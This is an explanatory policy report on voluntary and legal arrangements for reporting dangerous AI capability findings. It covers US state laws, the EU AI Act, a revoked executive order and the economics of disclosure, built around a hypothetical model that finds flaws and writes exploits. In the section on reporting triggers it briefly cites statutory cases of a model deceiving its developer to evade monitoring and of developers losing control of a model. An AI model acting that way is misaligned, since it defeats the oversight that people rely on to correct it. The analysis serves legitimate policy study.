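# Voluntary disclosure, contracts and coordinating bodies for dangerous AI capability findings

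## Dangerous capability findings and where no law requires reporting them

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could enable large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or action outside human control. AI developers, government institutes, specialist evaluators and independent researchers test models for such abilities. A capability finding is evidence, usually from one of these tests, that a model has a dangerous capability or is close to having one. Laws in California and the European Union require developers to report certain harmful events and to publish or file some test results when they release a model. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws seldom require anyone to report a finding when it is made. Developers and governments rely instead on voluntary arrangements: published results,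 promises to notify, testing agreements, contracts and sharing between companies. Some researchers have proposed a central body to receive reports.

### A finding without a victim

In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a large model but has not released it. Its security team gives the model the source code of forty widely used programs, including a file-transfer tool that hospitals use, and tells it to look for security flaws. In nine of the programs, the model finds a flaw that nobody knew about and writes a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to break in. The team has run the exploits only against its own machines, and nobody has been harmed.

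The team can handle the nine flaws in the usual way, by telling the maker of each program and waiting for a fix. But it has also learned that the model can find such flaws, which is the capability finding. That finding stays true after all nine fixes, and it matters for every program the team did not test.

An incident, unlike a finding, is an event in which a model caused or nearly caused harm. If an intruder had used the model to break into a hospital, there would be a date, a place and a victim with reason to complain. A finding may leave no outward sign if the finder, meaning whoever first holds it, stays silent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, makes much the same distinction. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as a reaction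 to a specific event that meets set criteria, and treats early knowledge about capabilities as something to share on a continuing, mostly voluntary basis.

A capability finding also differs from a flaw in a model's safeguards. Suppose the company trains its model to refuse requests for exploits, and a user finds a wording that gets around the refusal (a "jailbreak"). The company can fix that itself, but the model keeps the underlying ability, and a thief who stole the model could remove the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly classes jailbreaks as vulnerabilities and puts "capabilities of concern" in a separate category. Much of the work of reducing the danger from a capability falls to defenders, meaning the agencies, software makers and others able to limit the harm. They need a warning before the first attack so that they have time to act.

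### Which developers the laws cover

A statutory duty to report comes from legislation rather than from a promise or a contract. Four sets of rules matter here. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as bill SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws do not bind anyone until January. The European Union has its AI Act and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can voluntarily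 follow to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

The state laws share most of their wording. All three apply to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. "Large" frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide by the evaluation group METR for laboratory staff, that the European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations for a model deployed in the EU. They list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the Code's signatories. Meta declined to sign and must demonstrate compliance another way.

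The hypothetical company is large, based in California, active in New York and Illinois, and about to sell in Europe. The law requires the most of a company in this position.

Even so, most duties in the state laws apply only to "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few listed ways, which include giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and carrying out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition therefore covers a model that helps a person build a biological weapon but, on a plain reading, not one that helps a person break into a hospital's computer systems, because the person is supervising it. The company's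 model found its nine flaws under the direction of a security team, and a criminal could direct it in the same way. Kodama and Chen note that the American list includes autonomous cyberattacks, while the EU Code includes cyber offence as a whole.

### From training to release

Europe requires the earliest notice to authorities. Article 52 of the AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", or once the provider knows that it will. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source models are not exempt. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, which for most developers depends on computing power, so a provider can file it before anyone has tested what the model can do. From January, New York and Illinois will also require large developers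 to file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not test results.

Then comes the test. On the day the security team writes up its nine exploits, no state law makes a report due. The trigger for urgent reporting (the condition that makes a report due) is a "critical safety incident", and the laws admit four kinds:

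- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of the model and death or injury results;
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The clause might cover a model that tricked its monitors unprompted during a test of something else, but it would not cover a model that only did very well at writing exploits.

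SB 53 does reach this stage indirectly. It requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what protections it applies once a model crosses them. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework can be penalized. If the invented company's framework promised to tell a government agency about a model like this one, California could enforce the promise. But the law lists ten topics that a framework has to cover, and notifying anyone of a capability finding is not among them, so the company can leave the promise out and still comply.

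Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development. The company would have to take its finding into account when doing so, but the reports required under the article concern serious incidents. The Commission can also request information and access to models, under powers that began on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but it would have to suspect a problem before it knew what to request.

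Suppose the company now gives an outside evaluator access to the model to confirm the result. The state laws don't count this as deployment, because their definition excludes access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model, so it triggers no duty to publish. The evaluator has the same finding as the company but has no duty to report it to anyone. California accepts reports from any member of the public, but the channel is for critical safety incidents. The EU Code encourages outside testing, and Kodama and Chen note that it recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. Such testing gives more people knowledge of findings, but the duties remain with the developer.

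#### Internal use

Many companies use a new model for their own coding and research well before they release it, and may never release it. SB 53 covers this internal use by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they have made of the catastrophic risk from it. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The RAISE Act and the Illinois Act have the same requirement, except that the state must agree to any different schedule. Of the American reporting duties, this one comes closest to requiring developers to report a dangerous finding that hasn't harmed anyone.

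California's reporting requirement might cover the nine exploits in part. If the company assessed the chance that its model, running unsupervised on the company's own network, might attack other systems, the exploit results would be evidence in that assessment, and a summary would be due to the state within the quarter. That could mean a wait of up to three months, which is a long time for a hospital with an unpatched file-transfer tool. The summary could omit the danger that outsiders might one day misuse the model, because that is not a risk from internal use. The law also doesn't prescribe how much detail a summary must contain.

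The statutes also differ in their provisions for sharing internal-use summaries. California's lets officials share reports of critical safety incidents and reports from employees with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but that clause does not mention the summaries. The Illinois Act has the same omission. The RAISE Act expressly allows its office to forward the summaries to other governmental entities. None of the three requires anyone to warn the software makers who would have to write the fixes.

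European law is less clear about models that stay in-house. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It is uncertain whether that exclusion covers a model that a company never sells but uses for its daily work for a year.

#### Release and afterwards

The law first requires developers to disclose the finding, more or less directly, when they release the model. Before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer in California must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. The developer can comply by publishing on launch day, in which case defenders and attackers learn of the capability at the same moment. It may also redact whatever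 it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. A California State Assembly analysis observed that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and instead requires developers to explain whether and how they assess the risks.

The EU equivalent is the Safety and Security Model Report. Signatories of the Code must give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before they place a model on the market, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. It contains the developer's analysis of systemic risks and the steps taken against them. The Code's list of risks includes cyber offence without the American condition about human supervision, so the invented finding belongs in the report. Of all the duties in force in December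 2026, this one most clearly covers the nine exploits, though the AI Office might not receive the report until months after the test.

After a model's release, researchers may still find capabilities that the launch tests missed, for example by connecting the model to better tools. The state laws require a new transparency report when the developer deploys a substantially modified version, so a discovery about an unmodified model does not require one. The EU approach is more continuous. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that later development by the original provider belongs to the same model's lifecycle. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a risk process that developers must run at major deployment decisions, including significant updates.

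California and the EU would treat an attack on a hospital using the model very differently. If a human directed the attack and three people died, it would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California, because there would be fewer than fifty casualties and a human would be in control. The EU Code gives signatories ten days to report a death and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission has also said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

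| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the Code's scale |
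| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Consequence of a breach | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Commission action, including model recalls |

### The federal duty that ended in January 2025

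For a little over a year, the United States had a rule that covered the invented finding almost exactly. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies that were developing or intended to develop the most powerful models to give the federal government information "on an ongoing basis", including the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers. Until the government's standards agency had written guidance on such tests, companies were to supply the results of any they had run on a short list of subjects, which included lowering the barrier to biological weapons and "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits".

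That rule required a report whenever there was a test result on a named subject, however serious the result and whether or not the model had been released or caused harm. The interim threshold was 10^26 operations, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the Illinois law uses the same figure. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, which the state laws did not copy. A specialised model for designing proteins or viruses may therefore be too small for the state laws to cover, and it may also fail their requirement that a model be designed for "generality of output".

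The order placed no duty on outside finders, and section 4.2 did not set out how the government should pass a result on to defenders. Its main weakness was that it rested on presidential powers under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, and Congress had never voted for the reporting rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty.

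Congress has not replaced it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers put advanced models through a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deployment, so the government would see dangerous results without waiting for a company to send them. A federal law could also remove existing duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and both California and New York may let developers satisfy the incident rules by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois would also require equivalent independent audits. A federal statute that copied California's and overrode the other states' laws would lock in the existing triggers nationwide. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, opposes that outcome in *Why SB 53 Would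 be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) because it believes the California law lacks any systematic way to verify compliance.

### What remains without a duty

The laws leave several coverage gaps. A coverage gap is a finder, model, kind of finding or point in time that an arrangement does not cover.

Smaller developers are the most obvious gap. The state laws impose no reporting duty on developers below the computing threshold, whatever their models can do. A company above the threshold with revenue under $500 million must report critical safety incidents, but its transparency report need only cover details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to disclose any risk assessment or send summaries about internal use. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose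 significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary. In the EU, according to Orrick, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power, so a company can bring out a dangerous ability with a smaller modification and not count as a provider.

None of these laws requires outside evaluators, academics or government testers to tell the developer or the authorities about a dangerous capability they discover. Employees have no duty to report either, although California and Illinois protect some who do. The RAISE Act also entirely exempts academic AI research at New York's accredited universities.

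The reporting laws also have geographic limits. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and the EU's duties mainly cover models that reach the EU market. A company that builds and uses a model outside the reach of all four regimes does not have to file any of these reports, even though a dangerous model there can attack computers anywhere.

The last gap is that some findings trigger no reporting duty, even for the largest developer in California. In the hypothetical case, the company had no duty to report the result on the day of the test or when the outside evaluator confirmed it. During internal use, it had to summarise some of what it knew within about three months. If it never releases the model, it never has to publish the transparency report.

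A wider reporting trigger could close this gap, but the Frontier Model Forum argues that broad or vague triggers would obscure serious signals among trivial ones, and would discourage companies from sharing early warnings if sharing exposed them to regulators. The companies that fund the Forum would have to do the reporting, which is a reason for some caution about its view. Still, the problem it describes is real, because "close to dangerous" is harder to define than a death. Executive Order 14110 suggests that a rule could avoid this problem by requiring companies to report all results on a few named subjects and leaving the recipient to judge their severity. That approach does not reduce the volume of reports, and the order did not last long enough to show whether the government could have made use of them.

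Even where the law requires reporting, it may be hard to enforce, either because nobody can detect a failure to report or because the penalty is too small to matter. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects California to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and its attorney general's suspicions to detect violations. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, with access to unredacted documents, which should help. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York dropped audits from its final text. The fines are also small, since a million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer starts to count as large. In all three states, the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under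 these provisions.

### Six questions

Voluntary arrangements have to be judged by what they do where these duties do not apply. They can be compared using six questions that apply equally well to a statute, a contract or a public promise.

1. Who must report? A promise by a developer does not bind the evaluator who tested its model.
2. What triggers a report? The trigger may be harm, a release, a threshold that the developer sets for itself, or the mere existence of a test result.
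3. When is the report due? What counts is whether defenders hear before the model is in use, and how long they then have.
4. To whom does it go? The public, a regulator, a rival company and the maker of a vulnerable program can each do different things with it, and some of them can do damage.
5. What may the recipient do with it? An agency that cannot pass a report on, or a company that has agreed to keep it confidential, may know of a danger and be unable to warn anyone.
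6. What does a breach cost, and who would notice one?

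## Why a developer reports or withholds a finding

The company with nine working exploits has to decide for itself whether to tell anyone, because on the day of the test no law requires or forbids a report. Reporting would both help and harm the company, and most of these effects depend on who receives the report.

### Costs and benefits by audience

Before reporting a finding, a developer must check the result, remove details that an attacker could use and agree on the wording with others involved, which may delay a release. The report may also reveal research secrets, provide evidence for a later lawsuit, attract regulators' attention or teach attackers something new. But an early report gives defenders time to prepare, and it can earn the developer trust and a say in how officials and software makers respond.

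| | The public | A government | A rival developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Longest, because the text must be safe for anyone to read | Short if a secure channel already exists | Short if the companies already have an agreement |
| Lost secrets | Everyone learns that the ability exists | Few, unless officials leak or must publish | Most serious, because the reader can use every detail |
| Lawsuits | Anyone harmed later can cite the report | A court may later order its release | Small while the report stays private |
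| Regulatory attention | Indirect, through the press and legislators | Immediate | Little, apart from antitrust law |
| Dangerous knowledge | Reaches attackers and defenders together | Stays with a small group, which may include people who want to use it | May help the rival build the same ability |
| Time for defenders | All of them hear, but so do attackers | A head start for those the agency warns | Little, beyond the rival's own safeguards |
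| Trust | Widest, if outsiders can check the claim | Makes later cooperation easier | May bring reports in return |
| Influence | Over public debate | Over official warnings and their timing | Over how the industry tests |

Anthropic and OpenAI faced this choice in 2026, when their researchers separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). The statement, which came three days after a government announcement that referred to the discoveries, left out the methods and the exact dates.

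Time matters a great deal in this case because the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, and the main remedy is to move to newer "post-quantum" standards that rest on different principles. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Most organisations have fewer engineers to spare. Because the companies withheld the dates, outsiders cannot check how prompt the report was or how long other defenders waited for a warning.

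Going public also had a downside. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. A fuller account might have calmed people, but it would also have helped anyone trying to rediscover the weaknesses.

A developer that cooperates with outside evaluators can still keep evidence out of their public reports to protect commercial secrets. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, on condition that Anthropic could redact non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions,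 including one unfavorable to Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

AI has also made public warnings about software flaws riskier. When a software maker announces a fix, attackers can use it to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not installed the update. This used to take them a while. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI releases, argues that AI removes this delay, and that defenders then get a head start only while they have the newest model and attackers are a generation behind. A developer that accepts this argument has good reason to warn defenders privately before it tells the public.

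### Why silence can count as bad news

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why a company might publish even results that embarrass it. The argument holds only if the audience knows that the company has a result, the company can prove what the result is, and sharing it costs nothing.

Smith illustrates the argument in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose that only students above 3.8 show their grades. Observers will assume that the rest average 2.9, so students between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better by showing theirs. Once they do, the average among the remaining students drops to 2.45, and more of them show their grades. This continues until only the student with the lowest average has no reason to show it. Economists call this process unravelling.

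If voluntary disclosure worked for dangerous capabilities, the developer with the safest model would publish first and the developer with the next safest would follow. Outsiders would assume the worst about any developer that stayed silent, so a reporting law would be unnecessary.

The condition about proof is harder to meet for some findings than others. A security team can prove that its model writes exploits by showing an expert an exploit the model wrote. Proving that a model cannot write them is much harder, because a low score may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. So a developer with a safe model can't fully distinguish itself from one that tested its model poorly, and it gains less by publishing its results.

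In 1983, Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure does no harm in itself. Suppose that danger is spread evenly from 0 (harmless) to 1, and that reporting harms the developer as much as looking 0.1 more dangerous. A developer whose result is t then loses t + 0.1 if it reports. If it and every developer with a more dangerous result stay silent, the audience assumes the average of that group, so each loses (1 + t)/2. The two losses are equal at t = 0.8, so developers report everything below 0.8 and withhold the most dangerous 20% of results. If the harm from reporting is c, for any c below one half, the share withheld is 2c.

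Smith mentions that critics often fault this model for assuming that the cost of disclosure is the same whatever the firm has to reveal. With dangerous capabilities, the cost probably rises with the danger, because attackers and rivals can both learn more from a stronger result. That gives developers a further reason to withhold the worst findings.

### When nobody knows whether there is a result

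Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price but not change the company's future earnings. One of his answers was that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any information. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and be mistaken for one with no news.

The idea also applies to a capability test. A model's danger x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability p, the developer has tested the model and knows x. A developer that knows x can prove it for free, but a developer with no result cannot prove that it has none. Every developer wants its model to look as safe as possible.

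Let t be the level of danger the audience assumes when a developer publishes nothing. Publishing makes the developer look safer only if its result is below t, so t is also its cut-off for publishing.

To find t, consider who is silent:

- developers with no result, who make up a share 1 − p of all developers and whose models have an average danger of 1/2;
- developers with a result above t, who make up a share p(1 − t) and whose models have an average danger of (1 + t)/2.

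The audience's estimate is the average across both groups, weighted by size:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + p(1 − t)(1 + t)/2] / [(1 − p) + p(1 − t)]

The top of the fraction simplifies to (1 − pt²)/2 and the bottom to 1 − pt. Multiplying out gives 2t(1 − pt) = 1 − pt², or

pt² − 2t + 1 = 0

This equation has two solutions, but one of them is above 1 whenever p is below 1, and danger cannot exceed 1. The other is

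t = (1 − √(1 − p))/p

If the probability that the developer has a result is p = 0.5, t is about 0.59, so the developer withholds the most dangerous 41% of its results. If p = 0.9, t is about 0.76 and the developer withholds the most dangerous 24%.

The last column of the table below combines Verrecchia's disclosure cost, set at 0.1, with Dye's doubt about whether the firm is informed. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) studies the same combination in a more general model and finds that more than one outcome is possible only when the firm is almost certain to be informed.

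| Chance that the developer has a result | Share of results withheld if reporting is free | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a result | Share withheld if reporting costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 52% |
| 90% | 24% | 68% | 35% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% | 23% |
| 100% | None | No developer stays silent | 20% |

Even when the audience is 99% sure that a developer has a result, developers withhold the most dangerous 9% of results. The audience's remaining doubt is also unfair to developers who have nothing to report. If the audience thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has a result (p = 0.5), it assumes a danger of 0.59 for every silent developer, although the true average is 0.5 for those with no result and 0.79 for those hiding one.

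Smith suggests a rule of thumb for choosing between the two explanations. Costs are the more likely reason for a firm's silence if outsiders can be confident that it has the information, and Dye's model fits better if they can't tell. Outsiders can safely assume that the largest AI developers test for cyber and biological abilities, so costs probably explain most of what those companies withhold. Outsiders can be less certain about smaller developers, unusual abilities, and models in internal use that they may not know exist.

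#### A public record of tests

Dye's model suggests a remedy, which is to publish a list of the tests each developer has run. The list need not contain results, so it would reveal few secrets and teach attackers very little. But once people know that a test took place, the developer can no longer pass for one that never ran it. In the model, p rises to 1 for that test, and silence becomes a sign of a bad result.

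*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper about outside evaluators who work inside a developer, describes a contract term that would create such a record. The developer could block publication of the findings, but the purpose and dates of the review would still become public. The paper objects that readers would learn nothing about what the evaluators found. By Dye's reasoning, however, blocking publication would suggest that the findings were not reassuring, because a developer with a reassuring result has little reason to block it.

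That inference is weaker when the developer loses something by reporting. In the bottom row of the table, the developer withholds 20% of its results even though everyone knows it has them. Outsiders could not tell whether a report was blocked to hide a dangerous model or to protect a valuable trade secret.

The record also has to be complete, but a list that proves some tests happened can't prove that there were no others. For this reason, Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that a private auditor cannot certify that a firm has no information about a danger. They point out that the state, unlike an auditor, can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. A voluntary register would therefore work best for tests that involve someone outside the company.

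### Choosing not to test

A developer that doesn't want to report a dangerous finding can choose not to test for it. Polinsky and Shavell analyse this problem for ordinary products, where firms can pay to learn how much harm a product will do. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones, so it has a strong incentive to test. If firms must publish every result, fewer of them test. Either rule could be better for society, depending on whether the benefit of the extra testing under voluntary disclosure outweighs the harm from withheld results.

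In the Dye example with p = 0.5, a developer that tests and publishes only favorable results appears to have an average danger of 0.41, compared with 0.59 for one that does not test. If it had to publish every result, its average apparent danger would be 0.5, the same as that of a developer known not to have tested. Testing would no longer make a developer look less dangerous on average, so even a small cost would be a reason not to test. A complete public record of tests has the same drawback, because it also removes the option of hiding a result.

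*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) raises the same worry about AI, that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Executive Order 14110 was open to this problem because its interim rule covered the results of any relevant tests a company had run. California's requirement to summarise assessments of internal use has a similar weakness. The EU AI Act is stronger here because it obliges providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks.

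Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could also regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that it knows enough to do so. For example, American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. An AI developer could likewise run a required cyber test with few attempts and no specialist tools, and stop when the results started to look worrying. A useful record of tests would therefore have to show how hard the testers tried.

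The problem may be less severe for AI than Polinsky and Shavell's model implies. Firms in that model test mainly because the results affect what customers will pay, whereas an AI developer also needs to know what its system can do to secure it, sell it and use it safely. Anthropic and OpenAI say in their joint statement that they test cryptographic abilities to learn about them before release and to give defenders time.

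Legal liability can also change the incentive. Suppose a firm has to pay for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell show that such a firm may want to disclose even bad news if customers can take precautions, because warned customers suffer less harm. By the same logic, a developer that expected to pay for an attack on a hospital would want the hospital to patch its file-transfer tool. The developer would have much less reason to care if the hospital bore the loss.

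### When danger is an advertisement

The models so far assume that the developer wants its AI system to look safe, but some audiences want a powerful one. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders patch their systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman runs a competitor, so his accusation is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. But a company that wants to impress customers and investors has a reason to publish a frightening result.

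For an audience like that, the Dye example is reversed. With p = 0.5, the developer would publish results above 0.41 and withhold weaker ones, so the public would see too many dangerous findings rather than too few. A company facing both kinds of audience may withhold results at both extremes. Smith describes a model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news can prompt someone else to harm the firm, and in some of its equilibria the firm discloses only moderate results.

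Companies also publish more bad news than voluntary disclosure models predict, according to research on earnings forecasts that Smith cites. Managers may want a reputation for openness or fear a lawsuit if they delay, and both motives could apply to an AI developer.

#### Warnings that speed up rivals

A developer may withhold a finding because a warning could lead a rival to work faster. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a hazard and can warn the public. A warning prompts defenders to act, which makes an accident less likely. But the rival also takes it as a hint that the laboratory is ahead and may bring forward its own research, which makes an accident more likely. In the model, the most advanced laboratories withhold more of their findings because they lose most if a rival speeds up.

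In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28% of the others. A larger reward for reporting raises these shares to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning instead of 61% of them, and the warnings as a whole make an accident more likely. Without any outside reward, the warnings that laboratories choose to give always reduce the risk in the model, because a laboratory exposed to the same accident would have no reason to report at a loss to itself unless doing so lowered the risk.

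Ding then adds a confidential channel to defenders that the rival cannot see. At the smaller reward, the rival now speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and 31% of advanced laboratories report by one route or the other. The reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold. These figures come from assumed inputs and do not estimate how real laboratories behave, but they show that a confidential option can also make public warnings safer, because the laboratories with most to lose no longer have to choose between a public announcement and silence.

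Some evidence suggests that rivals react in this way. Shortly after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives vetted users access to its cyber tools, but the programme had existed since February, and Ding accepts that public records cannot show whether Anthropic caused the change. A clearer example comes from mathematics. OpenAI has said it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. If a rumour can redirect a laboratory's research that quickly, a verified warning probably can too.

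### Different detail for different recipients

Kolt and nine colleagues, from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, designed a reporting scheme with many of these incentives in mind. It covers evidence of dangerous capabilities as well as incidents and near misses, so developers could report before harm occurs. Kolt and colleagues identify four obstacles that discourage developers from taking part: the loss of commercially sensitive information, damage to reputation, exposure to lawsuits, and the fear that competitors won't take part. They also identify four problems that could undermine the scheme even if developers joined: developers may lack the resources to report well, reports may be wrong or incomplete, attackers may intercept them, and recipients may be unable to protect or act on them.

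Their main answer to the first obstacle is "differential disclosure", giving each recipient only the detail it needs. Governments, participating developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks and safeguards, but only governments would learn how a developer built and trained a model. A developer could share its most sensitive findings only with particular government agencies.

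The company with the nine exploits would therefore tell the government about its training methods and tell a wider group that its model can find flaws and write exploits. That protects the methods, but it gives rivals the kind of hint that makes them speed up in Ding's model. For such a finding, it may be wiser to tell the government first and other developers later, or to tell those developers only what they need to test their own models. Kolt and colleagues leave the timing open, including whether a report should be due on a set date or when a model crosses a danger threshold. They also don't list the makers of vulnerable software among the recipients, so a government agency or somebody else would still have to warn them.

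To protect reputations, the scheme would remove the developer's name from reports to competitors and experts, but trusted government bodies would still see it. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may guess the name. So few laboratories work at the frontier that a report of a striking new ability might point to only one or two.

Two further proposals deal with the fear of acting alone. One would give reports only to developers that contribute them. The other would have developers commit to the scheme together in advance, perhaps with a refundable bond. Committing early helps because a company finds it easier to promise to share results it doesn't yet know. But the promise has to limit what the company can decide later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company pledge to "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where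 this would help safety. That wording lets the company decide what is relevant and whether sharing it would help.

Developers and governments could adopt all of these measures without a new law. The remaining remedies mostly need legislation:

- **Protection from lawsuits.** Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour, meaning a rule that protects those who report in good faith from legal action or penalty. A company can promise not to sue people who report to it, but it can't stop an injured hospital from suing the company. Only the law can limit that claim, and a broad limit would weaken the incentive that liability creates to warn the hospital in the first place.
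- **Penalties for false or missing reports.** Members of a voluntary scheme can agree to penalties among themselves, but those would not bind a developer that never joined. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and auditors approved by a regulator to help detect it.
- **Money for the recipients.** An agency can start receiving reports with the staff it has. To judge them, keep them secure and act on them, it needs experts and a lasting budget, which usually depends on the legislature.

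## Published results and promises to notify governments

A developer that no law or contract requires to report a finding can still publish it or tell a government privately. The largest developers have written their own rules on both. Their rules on publishing are long and fairly detailed, but their promises to notify governments, where they have made any, are only about a sentence each.

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

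Developers publish their findings, and their plans for handling them, in several kinds of document. A safety framework, of the kind that California requires from large developers, is a standing policy on which abilities to test for and what to do when a model has them. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes how the developer tested the model and what it found. A risk report gives the developer's argument about how dangerous its models are overall, including those that only its own staff use. Anthropic publishes risk reports and has let METR review parts of them.

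At the hypothetical company, the security team would use the framework to classify the nine exploits. The public would probably first read about them in the system card on launch day. If the company kept the model in-house, a risk report might be the only public document to mention them, and the company would choose when to write it and how much to include.

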